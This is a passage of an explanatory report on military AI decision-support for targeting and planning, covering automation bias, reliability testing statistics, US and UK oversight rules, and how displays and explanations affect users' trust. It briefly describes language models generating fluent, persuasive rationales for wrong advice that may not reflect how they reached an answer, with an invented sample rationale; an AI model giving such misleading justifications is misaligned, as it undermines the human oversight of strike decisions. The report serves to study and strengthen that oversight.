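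This is a kind of omission error. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that the aircraft experiment could not detect such errors, because participants could revise an answer only after receiving advice. The Israeli participants judged strikes that someone had already proposed, so their approval rates contain no information about targets or protected buildings that the system missed. The Australian clips showed one obvious stranger at a time. Users could be sceptical of every recommendation they see and still depend heavily on the machine to select what they look at.

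The number of recommendations also affects how carefully people can check them. Shereshevsky compares a human process that identifies 100 targets in a year with an AI system that generates 50 a day. If the same number of people had to review all the AI's targets, they could spend less than 1 per cent as much time on each one. Shereshevsky considers this speed and scale a more profound risk than automation bias, because it could greatly increase destruction even if every strike were lawful. The argument is theoretical, but it is relevant to reliance because officers who would question a recommendation if they had an hour may be unable to do so in a minute.

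Organisations can also cause over-reliance even when individuals are not biased. Kahn and colleagues note that standard procedures could instruct personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, question the common view that these systems are benign because they merely assist human decisions. Experiments that leave participants free to choose can't show how people behave when their commander expects them to follow the system.

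Over-reliance may not always be the dominant problem. Research on algorithm aversion suggests that people become more cautious about machines as the stakes rise, which fits the Israeli results on collateral damage. Kahn and colleagues add that people tend to blame harmful actions more than equally harmful failures to act. A strike on the wrong building because of a bad recommendation will probably lead to an inquiry, while a correct warning that an officer ignored may never come to light. Automation bias may get some of its attention because the errors it causes are easier to see.

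Whether military users rely on AI too much or too little probably depends on how much experience they have with it. They don't seem to defer automatically to an unfamiliar tool, especially when civilian lives are at risk, and some are more hesitant to rely on it than on a human analyst. After long use of a tool that is usually right, they are more likely to rely on it too much than too little, but the evidence for this comes mainly from research outside the military.

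### Conditions that remain untested

Errors of omission would be fairly simple to test directly. Researchers could show two groups of analysts the same several hours of drone video, giving only one group software that marks most of the military vehicles but misses some. If the group with the software found fewer of the vehicles it missed, the software would have made them less attentive. To study the effect of accuracy, researchers could compare software that misses one vehicle in five with software that misses one in a hundred. They could track the analysts over several weeks to see whether their attention declined.

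The participants would also need to be more varied. West Point cadets and Australian trainees will become officers, but many had little or no experience of jobs that involve these systems. Kahn and colleagues recommend repeating their experiment with non-commissioned officers, other branches of the military, and mid- or late-career officers. Experienced analysts may spot more of a tool's mistakes, or they may have become so used to automation that they spot fewer.

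None of the four experiments tested a language model that summarises intelligence or drafts a plan. A user can compare an aircraft with a diagram of its wings and tail, but checking a summary may require reading all the reports behind it, which is the work the software was meant to save. A summary can also leave out an important report without the reader knowing it exists.

None of these studies put people in a chain of command, either. In a real unit, a soldier may pass on a recommendation because an officer will check it, and the officer may approve it because the soldier has already approved it. Kahn and colleagues suggest laboratory experiments with teams, which could test how standard procedures affect reliance.

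## Testing a system so that users have grounds for confidence

Soldiers can rarely find out for themselves how reliable a system is, so they depend on what others tell them about its tests. The West Point cadets gave more weight to an adviser described as extensively tested, but such a description helps users only if the tests are relevant to the job they are doing.

Test and evaluation is a military's formal process for establishing what a system can do, with which users and under which conditions. It starts with defining the task. Testers then try the software alone, with users and in the field, monitor it after release and test it again after each update. Each step gives users grounds for different conclusions.

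### Testing the software, then the software with its users

The claim that software "finds missile launchers" is too vague to test. A testable claim might be that it finds at least 90 per cent of launchers in daytime drone video of open country, and wrongly marks no more than 2 per cent of other vehicles as launchers. The definition of the task should also state who will use the software, how long they will have to decide, and what camouflage and decoys to expect. At this stage users learn only what the later results will cover, but that is already useful. An analyst on the night shift, for example, can see that results from daytime video will not apply to their work. CSET warns that flexible systems without well-defined uses can confuse operators and lead to misuse. General-purpose chatbots are the hardest to define uses for, because nobody can list everything a staff officer might ask one.

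Testers then run the software on video that its developers didn't use to train it. Suppose it exactly meets both targets and 1 in 500 vehicles on the analyst's road is a launcher. For 10,000 vehicles, the results would be roughly as follows.

| | Launchers | Other vehicles | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software marks it | 18 | 200 | 218 |
| Software doesn't mark it | 2 | 9,780 | 9,782 |

The software classifies 98 per cent of the vehicles correctly, but only 18 of its 218 marks (about 8 per cent) are on real launchers. Software that never marked anything would score 99.8 per cent but find no launchers. If the testers had used equal numbers of launchers and other vehicles, about 98 per cent of the same software's marks would have been correct. From this step, users learn how often the software finds a launcher and how often it wrongly marks another vehicle, in video like the test video. To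 judge how far to trust a mark, they also need to know how rare launchers are where they work.

Testers can check the software's confidence scores at the same time. If only 60 of every 100 marks with a 90 per cent score are correct, the analyst with four minutes to decide is relying on a score that is far too high.

A good test result for the software alone doesn't show that it helps anyone. The US Department of Defense's main rule for weapons with autonomous functions, Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), includes human error and faulty interaction between people and machines in its definition of failure. A test without operators would therefore miss some of the failures the rule covers. Suppose the software marks 90 of 100 launchers, but the analyst, tired of false alarms, accepts only 80 per cent of those marks and spots 3 of the 10 launchers the software missed. Together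 they find 75. If the analyst would have found 78 alone, the software has made the result worse.

Testers need two similar groups of people who resemble the eventual users and have normal training and a normal workload. One group does the job with the software and the other does it without. If the group with the software does better, a user can conclude that the software helps people like them with cases like those in the test.

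Field tests add weather, poor communications, fatigue and an opponent. *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, explains that operational testing assesses whether a weapon will be useful in combat as well as whether it meets its specifications. The opposing team should be free to cover launchers, build decoys and jam signals. If the software still works, users know that it can cope with that terrain and that opponent. Field tests are expensive and testers can usually afford only a few runs, so it is harder to establish how often the software will cope.

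### How much a small test can prove

Suppose a system completes 30 field runs without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of 30 clean runs is (1 − *p*)³⁰. Testers can work out the failure rate at which that chance would be only 5 per cent:

(1 − *p*)³⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095

A system that completes 30 test runs without a failure could still have a failure rate of up to about 9.5 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. If each run was one alert, an analyst who handles 50 alerts a day could face almost five failures daily.

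| Independent runs without failure | Highest failure rate compatible with the result, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a system is at least 99 per cent reliable takes 299 test runs if none fail, or 473 if one fails. With only 30 runs, testers can rule out failure rates above 9.5 per cent if none fail, or above about 15 per cent if one fails, at the same level of confidence.

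These figures are upper limits, and the system may fail much less often. "95 per cent confidence" here means that a system that failed 9.5 per cent of the time would complete 30 runs without failure only one time in twenty. This is different from a 95 per cent probability that this particular system fails less than 9.5 per cent of the time.

The assumption of independence is easy to break. Thirty passes over the same three trucks on one sunny afternoon provide much less evidence than thirty passes over different trucks on different days. Testers who want to know about several conditions also have to divide their runs among them. If they do ten runs in open country, ten in towns and ten at night, all without failure, the ceiling on the failure rate for each condition alone is about 26 per cent. An analyst who works only in towns can't use the lower figure for all 30 runs unless there is good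 reason to think the software works equally well in all three conditions.

Simulation can provide thousands of runs cheaply, but they all share the simulator's mistakes. If its designers made every tarpaulin too smooth, even ten thousand runs will reveal little about how the system handles real tarpaulins. Testers can use simulation to find the conditions that cause problems for the system, then focus their limited field runs on those conditions.

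### When the conditions or the software change

The calculation assumes that future runs resemble the test runs. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), a June order on AI in national security, defines reliability as performance without failure "under given conditions" and robustness as the ability to keep performing in varied circumstances, including ones outside the intended conditions. A system can be reliable without being robust, and a test in one place is mainly evidence about its reliability.

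A change of terrain can bring backgrounds and vehicles that the tests did not include. Suppose tests in open country put the software's failure rate at no more than 1 per cent, and the unit then moves a fifth of its work into towns, where nobody has tested it. The tests alone now show only that the overall failure rate is no more than 20.8 per cent, because the software could fail every time in towns. It almost certainly won't, but the evidence for that has to come from elsewhere, such as knowledge of how the software works or tests of similar software.

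An enemy looks for the cases in which the software fails. If enemy crews discover that a tarpaulin hides a launcher from the software, they will put tarpaulins on every launcher, and a weakness that appeared in one test run in a hundred may then appear in most real encounters.

A new version of the model is strictly a different system, so earlier test results suggest roughly what to expect but don't prove that the new version performs as well. For example, developers may retrain the model on video of towns and make it worse in open country without noticing.

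For these reasons testing has to continue after release. Under the Department of Defense directive, officials can approve the fielding of most new autonomous weapons only after a monitoring regime is in place to identify changes in the operating environment, the data inputs and the way people use the system. For the analyst's software, a unit could check a random sample of outputs each week against another source. The sample should include video in which the software marked nothing, so that the unit can find launchers it missed.

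Small samples limit monitoring too. Suppose a unit checks 50 outputs a week and investigates whenever it finds at least two errors. If the error rate rises from 1 to 5 per cent, the unit has about a 72 per cent chance of noticing in any given week. If the rate stays at 1 per cent, it will still investigate in about 9 per cent of weeks. After a month with no investigations, a user may conclude that a large deterioration is unlikely, provided the checkers could determine the right answers.

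If testers started from nothing after each update, a supplier that updates its software monthly would need 3,588 runs a year without a failure to support a claim of 99 per cent reliability for every version. In practice, testers rerun old cases automatically and add new ones for whatever changed. This catches many faults, but developers who see the same test cases repeatedly may improve the software only on those cases.

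Under the directive, testers must check that later changes have not degraded critical safety features. An autonomous weapon that has passed senior review must be reviewed again if its algorithms, missions, environment, targets or the expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those that officials approved. The directive also requires testing to confirm that developers can quickly reprogram a system's autonomy algorithms. Both requirements make sense because the software has to change when an enemy adapts, but every quick fix leaves users with a less tested version.

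### What "tested" can hide

A "tested" label may refer to any of these steps, from trials on recorded video alone to three weeks of trials against an opposing force. A user would learn more from a label such as "version 4.2; 600 daytime clips of open country; found 540 of 600 launchers; not tested in towns or with operators".

Suppliers' claims need particular care because suppliers choose which results to advertise. Suppose ten companies each offer a system that fails 10 per cent of the time, and each system gets 30 test runs. Each has a 4 per cent chance of completing all 30 without failure, but the chance that at least one of the ten will do so is about 35 per cent. That company can truthfully advertise 30 runs without failure, though its product is no better than the rest. The same thing happens when one company tests ten versions and publishes only the best result. Buyers should ask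 how many tests were run in total, who chose the test cases and whether the version on sale is the one tested.

The supplier may also have tested the system for a different purpose. A company's test results for summarising documents are little evidence of how well its model would choose targets. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a Pentagon order that vendors accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. Permission to use a model for a task is not evidence that anyone has tested it on that task.

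### Can anyone test a plan?

*From Reliability to Fit* (Pfaff, 2026) argues that reliability is the wrong standard for generative systems that help commanders plan, because plans and predictions can't be checked against a set of correct answers, as the identification of a vehicle as a launcher can. Pfaff, who directs a research department at the US Army War College, is writing about systems such as the Army's Next Generation Command and Control, which brings data from previously separate systems into one continuous picture.

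Pfaff accepts reliability as a standard for software that classifies objects, because operators can in principle check an identification and developers can retrain the model if it was wrong. But the outcome of a plan may not show whether the plan was good, since the best available plan can fail and one based on a spurious correlation can succeed. Pfaff borrows a distinction from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King between puzzles, which have a right answer that more data can help find, and mysteries, which don't. The location of the enemy's tanks is a puzzle, while what the enemy will do next is closer to a mystery.

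Pfaff also cites Zerilli and colleagues, who argue that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because users stop paying attention and lose their skills. This is a reason to test people and software together, although a more accurate tool can still be safer than a less accurate one.

Pfaff proposes judging how well the people, software, data and procedures, taken as one system, fit the environment in which they work. Representational fit means that the system picks up the relevant information and presents it accurately and clearly, without demanding too much effort from users. Inferential fit means that it produces plausible explanations that suit the context and can guide action. Adaptive fit means that those explanations support timely decisions and that people revise them in response to feedback. Commanders and staffs would assess all three in every decision cycle and look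 for signs that their understanding was diverging from events.

Suppose a staff and its software predict an attack from the north. Representational fit would be poor if the software had left out reports of bridging equipment in the south. If it included the reports but the explanation did not account for them, the weakness would be inferential. If the enemy then moved south and the staff took two days to drop the prediction, adaptive fit would be poor. All these judgements can be made without knowing in advance where the attack will come. *Fighting with Data* (Pfaff, 2026), the longer study behind the article, presents the same framework as a response to systems that work by probabilities and whose reasoning is often opaque.

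There is also a good case for keeping measurable standards, because much of a plan consists of problems with definite answers. Testers can count how often the software invents a unit, cites a report that doesn't exist, sends heavy vehicles over a weak bridge or proposes something the rules of engagement forbid. They can also plant an important report among hundreds of others and measure how often the software includes it in the summary.

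Researchers can also test predictions in bulk. A single outcome cannot refute a forecast that gives an attack a 70 per cent chance, but if the software makes 100 separate forecasts at 70 per cent and only 45 come true, it is overconfident, and users should trust its forecasts less. This works only if the forecasts are specific enough for people to agree afterwards on whether they came true. To test whole plans, researchers could ask two groups of staff officers to write them, one with the software and one without, then run the plans through wargames and have judges rate them without knowing which group wrote which. Researchers could also measure how much the judges disagree.

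If fit replaces such tests, a further problem is that users assess it themselves, and a fluent but mistaken explanation may already have influenced their judgement. Unless someone sets a threshold beforehand, a commander under pressure to adopt a system can always find that it fits. Pfaff compares trust in such a system to trust in one's senses, and observes that predators need to catch only enough prey to survive. But a commander may plan a major attack only once, so cannot learn from repeated failures as a predator does, and other people die if the attack fails.

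Pfaff is right that no accuracy score can certify a plan, and the three kinds of fit are a useful guide to what testers should examine. They are much less useful as a substitute for testing, because most of what makes fit good or bad can be measured. After good tests, a staff officer could reasonably conclude that the software rarely invents facts, seldom omits important reports and gives forecasts that are about as uncertain as they should be, but would still have to judge whether to adopt a particular plan.

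### American and British rules in late 2026

The Department of Defense directive requires realistic testing of every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon, whichever route the Pentagon uses to buy it. Most new autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The deputy secretary can waive that review in cases of urgent military need, but the waiver doesn't cover the testing requirements. The standard for testing is "sufficient confidence", in proportion to the harm an unintended attack could cause. The directive gives no reliability figure and leaves officials to set minimum thresholds.

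The directive also doesn't apply to systems that aren't weapons, so its coverage of decision-support software is unclear. Its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes one that uses autonomy to point out potential targets to an operator. The launcher-detection software would therefore seem to fall under the directive if it were part of an armed drone, but perhaps not if it ran on an analyst's computer, even though either could lead to the same strike. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating the whole chain of software that leads to a strike as a weapon system.

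In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Clark, a Hudson Institute researcher, says that the Pentagon used many AI decision-support systems to plan strikes in the 2026 war with Iran, and that legislators now want some governance of such tools. Senator Ruben Gallego asked the Pentagon in June how the next version of its directive would prevent friendly fire, including incidents that result from targeting recommendations. Gallego (2026) also questioned whether the Pentagon had time to analyse the risks.

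The White House memorandum set the deadline, giving the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, to update the directive. As of early December, the January 2023 text still appears to be the latest published version. The memorandum also gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI. It calls for "rigorous" testing, and for the most advanced models to be available to national security staff "without delay". It also requires agencies to ensure that no company can materially modify a system that personnel depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This would directly help users, because otherwise a company could replace the version that testers approved and an analyst might not notice.

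Fewer people now oversee the tests. The directive gives the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation several jobs, including setting standards for realistic tests and for collecting data after fielding. In *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (May 2025), Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military staff and drop its "non-statutory" functions. It had 94 staff before, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). Hegseth argued that redundant functions slowed the delivery of good weapons, and expected to save $300 million a year, as Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon’s Independent Test Office* (2025) reports. POGO points out that the office also lost its authority to hire contractors, who had made up for gaps in its expertise.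 Some of the office's work on AI may rest on the directive rather than a statute, which would put that work at particular risk under Hegseth's order.

The cuts weaken the independent check on the armed services' own tests, but those tests continue, so the cuts don't show that any particular system is unreliable. Hegseth's January 2026 strategy could also weaken that check, because it lists test and evaluation among the areas with "blockers" to remove. Outsiders have little information to judge by. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) describes the Pentagon as largely unforthcoming about how it applies the directive. In August 2026 the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) was pressing for unclassified versions of the test office's reports, which it argued the law requires.

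Britain's 2024 rule, Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936), has a wider scope. It applies to AI across defence, from back-office software to the front line, so it covers decision support as well as weapons. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, the rule's standard for human control is "appropriate human oversight". Each of 17 defence organisations has named a senior officer for responsible AI, who submits a yearly statement backed by auditable evidence. Local managers handle most risks, but novel, contentious or high-risk uses may need approval from very senior officials or ministers.

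The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), the first report on these officers' work, describes assurance as gathering evidence and structuring it into a logical argument about how much confidence a system deserves. This is close to what users need, but the officers do not develop, test or certify systems. They report on whether an organisation has suitable procedures, and *Laying the Groundwork* contains no test results for any system. A British analyst therefore cannot judge how often a particular tool is wrong from the fact that the Army has a responsible AI officer.

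The ministry calls its implementation "formative" and says that turning general policy into guidance for particular uses is unfinished. It also reports that suppliers vary in quality and contract terms are inconsistent. In their statements, all the officers identified a shortage of suitably qualified staff as the most significant challenge. The United States has more demanding written requirements for testing weapons, while Britain's rule covers more of the software that analysts and planners use. Both countries are short of the people needed to check the evidence.

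## What the display should show the user

Testers may know that the launcher-detection software often mistakes covered cargo trucks for launchers, but this helps only if the analyst also knows it when deciding about a covered truck. That depends largely on the display. Transparency is what a system shows its user about its inputs, reasoning, confidence and limits, and an explanation is one form of it.

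The display can show at least five kinds of information. The timings in the table are suggestions, and experiments have tested few of them.

| Information | What the user can do with it | When to show it |
|---|---|---|
| Source data | Compare the advice with the video or report behind it | Whenever there is time to look |
| Reasons | See what the system took into account and what it missed | When the user may know something the system doesn't |
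| Confidence | Decide which advice to check first | Always, if testers have compared it with real results |
| Known limits | Recognise a case that the tests did not cover | When the present case meets a limit, since users soon ignore a permanent warning |
| Alternatives | Consider what else the object or plan could be | When the second choice is nearly as likely as the first |

### The Army's transparency model

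Many military experiments follow a model from the US Army Research Laboratory, which Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) set out in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*. It draws on Mica Endsley's theory of situation awareness, in which people perceive what is around them, understand what it means and predict what will happen next. The model lists what an operator needs to know about an "agent", meaning software that proposes or takes actions.

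- **Level 1 is what the system is doing**, including its current state, its goals and the action it proposes. The launcher-detection software has marked a truck as a launcher and recommends it as a target.
- **Level 2 is why**, including the system's reasoning and the constraints it considered. The truck's length and outline match a launcher's, and the software has only one video to go on.
- **Level 3 is what the system expects**, including the likely consequences, the chance of success and the uncertainty in both. The truck will reach the town in three to five minutes, and there is a 40 per cent chance that it isn't a launcher.

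Chen and colleagues do not require every display to show all three levels, because an operator who is short of time may need only the proposed action and its expected outcome. They also do not expect more transparency always to raise trust, because an operator who sees more of an unreliable system should trust it less. They want operators to accept more of the accurate advice and override more of the inaccurate advice. They expect the extra reading to add to the operator's workload, and suggest that simple graphics could limit the increase.

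### Experiments with unmanned vehicles

*Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) is a well-known early test in which participants directed a team of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, an agent recommended a best plan and a second choice. Participants did eight missions at each of three levels of transparency, and in three of each eight the agent was wrong because of outside information, such as the commander's intent. Performance and trust rose with transparency, but workload and response time did not.

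Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2020) used a similar task, defending a base, in *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance*. One display showed only the vehicles and their proposed routes, a second added the agent's reasoning, and a third also added the uncertainties. With more transparency, people performed better and calibrated their trust better. Their workload did not rise significantly, but they took longer to respond.

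Overall performance can improve because people accept more right advice, reject more wrong advice, or both. Later Australian experiments measured the two separately. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), 131 students chose between two unmanned vehicles on 200 missions, weighing travel time, fuel use and how easily an enemy could spot each vehicle. Software recommended one of them and was right 75 per cent of the time. On half the missions, a fuller display included bar charts showing which conditions the software had counted and by how much. If the software had overlooked rain, for example, the rain symbol was missing from the chart, and a student could notice the omission by checking the map.

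With the fuller display, students accepted right advice more often, decided faster and reported less workload, but they did not reject wrong advice more often. Each student saw about 25 wrong recommendations with each display, giving more than 3,000 decisions per display across the group, so the experiment had a fair chance of detecting a sizeable improvement in how often they rejected wrong advice.

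*Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) pools six experiments with this kind of task and finds the same pattern. More transparency helped people distinguish right advice from wrong, but it also made them more inclined to agree with whatever the software recommended. Both effects lead people to accept right advice. When the advice is wrong, the effects work against each other, and in these experiments they roughly cancelled out.

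The benefit is also not fully reliable. The pooled studies include two new experiments by Tatasciore and colleagues, with 73 and 88 students. In the first, the fuller display did not make decisions more accurate. In the second, it made students more likely to accept correct advice but, again, no more likely to reject wrong advice.

Reviews of the wider research on transparency disagree. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, describe a meta-analysis by Sargent and others in which transparency greatly improved accuracy. Rajabiyazdi combined ten studies in *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency* and could not conclude that transparency improves performance on average. The term can mean a bar chart, a paragraph of text or a briefing before the task, which makes the disagreement less surprising. It also makes an average across studies a poor guide to how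 a particular display will perform.

### How an explanation can persuade without informing

An explanation helps a user judge whether advice is right only if it would look different when the advice was wrong. The missing rain symbol meets this condition. A statement that the software "considered all relevant conditions" does not, because the software could display it even after overlooking the rain. Such a statement may still make the advice more convincing, but equally so whether the advice is right or wrong.

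Explanations can also make people less careful. In *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017), participants supervised a convoy of three vehicles and decided whether to follow an agent's suggestions to change route. When participants knew only about their current route, seeing the agent's reasoning made them less complacent. Adding ambiguous information made them more complacent again, and their performance fell. When participants also had information about the alternative route, seeing the agent's reasoning made little difference.

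One remedy would be to show the analysis without a recommendation, so that users have to think for themselves. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) tested this with 142 students in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*. Without a recommendation, students were slightly better at spotting faulty information (94 per cent correct, compared with 93) but chose the right vehicle less often (85 per cent of the time, compared with 89). The recommendations were right 82.5 per cent of the time, so students who received them did better than if they had always followed them. For this task at least, it would have been better to keep the recommendation.

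People may also trust a system because it agrees with them. Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025), in *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, asked 263 civilians to decide which casualties to treat first and then to rate an AI that had faced similar cases. Participants trusted the AI more when its choice matched theirs. Those who saw no explanation gave somewhat lower ratings, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.10). Smith and colleagues suggest that explanations help most when the user already agrees with the AI, though their test of that was not significant either. If they are right, explanations would help least when the user and the system disagree, which is when the user most needs help.

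Language models can make up convincing justifications for wrong advice. Any reason a model gives is itself generated text and may not describe how the model reached its answer. Perry (2026), a US Air Force officer who favours using these models in military planning, calls their reasoning "untraceable" in *Trust but Verify*.

Testers can check whether a model's stated reason affected its prediction. If the stated reason for predicting an attack is a report about bridging equipment, they can remove the report and run the model again. If the prediction and confidence stay the same, the report probably wasn't the reason. They can also have the model generate an argument for the opposite conclusion. If staff officers find both arguments equally convincing, they know they can't use the model's fluency to judge which conclusion is true.

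### What a confidence score adds

In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, about half the students also saw whether the software was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, after learning that these meant 90 and 60 per cent. The labels were accurate, but students who saw them made no better decisions overall. They accepted more advice when the software was highly confident and rejected more when it was only somewhat confident, whether the advice was right or wrong.

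A short calculation helps to explain this. Let *c* again be the harm of following wrong advice relative to that of rejecting right advice, and let *p* be the probability that the advice is right. The expected harm is *c*(1 − *p*) from following it and *p* from rejecting it. A user with nothing else to go on should therefore follow the advice only when

*p* > *c* / (*c* + 1)

In the experiment both errors counted equally, so *c* was 1 and the threshold was 50 per cent. Both labels were above it, so a student relying on the advice alone should have followed it every time. The labels would change that student's best choice only if *c* were between 1.5 and 9. If following wrong advice is ten times as harmful as rejecting correct advice, the threshold is about 91 per cent, and neither label is high enough to justify acting without a further check.

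An earlier experiment by McGuirl and Sarter had a better result. Pilots who saw how confident a system was in its advice about ice on the aircraft were less prone to automation bias. Low-confidence advice was right only 25 per cent of the time, so pilots could do well by rejecting it. A confidence score is most useful when it changes what the user should do, either by crossing the threshold or by showing which cases to check first.

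Pharmer and colleagues found no benefit from confidence estimates on a simulated ship's collision-avoidance aid. When they told people before the task which factors the aid considered, including the rule that a ship should pass behind the other vessel, people followed the aid more often and steered more safely. However, the comparison was with an earlier version of the aid that did not consider the rule, so the improvement may have come from the new advice as well as from the explanation.

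Users may dislike seeing uncertainty even when it helps them. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016), performance rose but usability appeared to fall when an interface for managing unmanned vehicles showed uncertainty. Armed forces that choose the display with the best user ratings could lose useful information.

### One recommendation, three displays

The analyst's covered truck shows what these choices mean in practice. All the details below are invented. The simplest display is a bare score:

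> Track 117: missile launcher. Confidence 90%. Recommendation: nominate as target.

A language model could add a fluent rationale:

> Track 117 is highly likely to be a mobile missile launcher. Its length and covered profile are consistent with a launcher under a tarpaulin, and its movement towards the town fits the enemy's known practice of hiding launchers among buildings. The chance to strike with little risk to civilians will soon pass, so nominate the track as a target now.

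A third display could give the source data and a stated uncertainty:

For example, the display could identify track 117 as a covered vehicle and possible missile launcher, with a cargo truck as the alternative. It would show that of 120 past marks on covered vehicles with scores near 90%, 72 were launchers (60%; likely range 51–69%). It would explain that the identification is based on length and outline in one drone video, and let the user open three frames with the measured edges marked. It would also show that the wheels and launch rail are not visible and that there is no radar or radio report. Finally, it would show that a second drone can view the wheels in 70 seconds and that the vehicle will reach town in about 4 minutes.

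The reading times below assume 240 words a minute, and the other times are rough estimates.

| Display | Time to read | What the analyst could check | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare score | 2 seconds | The truck in the video, with no guidance on what to look for; nothing about the score | 20–30 seconds |
| Fluent rationale | 15 seconds | Whether the truck is long and covered | 10 seconds |
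| | | Whether the enemy really hides launchers in towns | Several minutes, to find and read the reports |
| Source data | 20 seconds | The outline, against the marked frames | 20 seconds |
| | | The wheels, with the second drone | About 90 seconds |

The rationale contains little evidence that the truck is a launcher. The truck's length and outline already produced the score, so the analyst should not count them again. If the road leads to the town, a furniture truck on it would be moving towards the town too. The closing opportunity is a reason to act quickly if the truck is a launcher, but it has no bearing on whether the truck is one.

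The second drone offers new evidence. Suppose it would see a launcher's wheel arrangement on 70 per cent of launchers and 5 per cent of cargo trucks. If it sees that arrangement, the probability that the truck is a launcher rises from 60 to about 95 per cent. If it doesn't, the probability falls to about 32 per cent. With harms weighted ten to one, the threshold for passing the recommendation on is 91 per cent. This lies between the two results, so the check could settle the analyst's decision. Reading the display, looking at the frames and waiting for the drone would take a little over two minutes, leaving the commander less than two.

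This example favours the third display because it assumes that the unit has kept a record of past marks and has a spare drone. Without the drone, the display would still correct the misleading 90 per cent figure, but the analyst might not resolve the doubt in time. The record could also be misleading if most of the 120 vehicles came from different terrain.

### The case against showing more

The most direct evidence against transparency comes from the US Army's aeromedical laboratory. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026) had 24 Army aviators do four simulated cockpit tasks at once, with automation that could take over some of them. In half the sessions, a display showed the automation's state and reasons. In those sessions the aviators had a higher workload, understood the situation less well and were worse at anticipating what would come next.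 The display did not significantly raise their trust, which depended more on whether they could choose when the automation took over.

Vogl and colleagues recommend keeping such displays simple by default and showing details selectively or on demand. Their aviators did not have to judge recommendations that might be wrong, so the experiment shows how an extra panel burdens a busy person but not whether it could help them catch bad advice. A driving experiment with 48 people, *When more is less*, also suggests showing a moderate amount of information, since drivers with a medium level of transparency had lower workload and better awareness of their situation.

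Even a short delay can matter. In the experiment by Gegoff and colleagues, correct decisions took an average of 14.2 seconds without the extra information and 17.8 seconds with it. For an analyst who receives a recommendation every 15 seconds, an hour's recommendations would take 71 minutes to process instead of 57, so the analyst would fall behind or start skipping the details. But how a display presents information can matter as much as how much it contains. The most detailed display in the experiment was faster to use than the one with medium detail (15.7 seconds compared with 19.9), which Gegoff and colleagues think was because it used simple symbols to show how the system had reached each score.

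Extra detail can also give users false assurance. They may feel they have checked a recommendation because they have looked at its charts. The stronger tendency to agree in the pooled Australian experiments is consistent with this.

The evidence for showing details on demand, as a compromise, is weak. Tatasciore and colleagues let students choose when to see a fuller display. The students asked for it on 39 per cent of missions in one experiment and 43 per cent in the other, and used the advice no better than with a fixed display. In the second experiment, 21 of the 88 students never asked for it. In the first, students asked more often when a mission seemed difficult, but not when a mistake would have worse consequences for them. An analyst who feels sure about a truck may therefore not open the frames, even if a mistake would be serious. A designer could instead make the details appear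 automatically when a case is outside the tested conditions or a wrong strike would be especially harmful, but this also needs testing.

### Testing whether a display helps

A good display makes users more likely to accept right advice and more likely to reject wrong advice. Total accuracy can rise even if the display doesn't help users reject wrong advice. In the invented results below, 80 of 100 recommendations are right and 20 are wrong. Following a wrong recommendation does ten times as much harm as rejecting a right one.

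| Display | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Correct decisions | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 64 of 80 | 12 of 20 | 76 | 96 |
| Persuasive | 76 of 80 | 6 of 20 | 82 | 144 |
| Easy to check | 64 of 80 | 17 of 20 | 81 | 46 |

The persuasive display produces the most correct decisions and the most harm. An evaluator who looked only at accuracy would choose it.

Testers can assign displays at random to similar groups of users. Wrong recommendations should appear with the reasons and confidence scores the system actually produces for them, because if testers write weak explanations instead, the errors will be too easy to spot. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in correct rejections from 60 to 75 per cent, testers need about 150 wrong recommendations for each display, even if every decision is independent. If the system is right 95 per cent of the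 time, that means about 3,000 recommendations per display. Testers can include a higher share of errors to save time, but users may then become warier than they would be in service.

Trust ratings can't replace this test. In the pooled Australian experiments, the fuller display raised trust without improving the rejection of wrong advice.

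## Training users and bringing a system into a unit

A display can show the analyst that the software identified a covered truck from its outline alone. The analyst also has to know that a tarpaulin can give a cargo truck the outline of a launcher, and armed forces usually teach this in training. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023 and more than fifty states have endorsed, commits governments to train the people who use military AI or approve its use, including commanders who only sign off on a recommendation. The training should give them enough understanding of a system's abilities and limits to judge when to use it and "to mitigate the risk of automation bias". The commitment isn't legally binding, and each state decides what to teach and whether to check that the training works.

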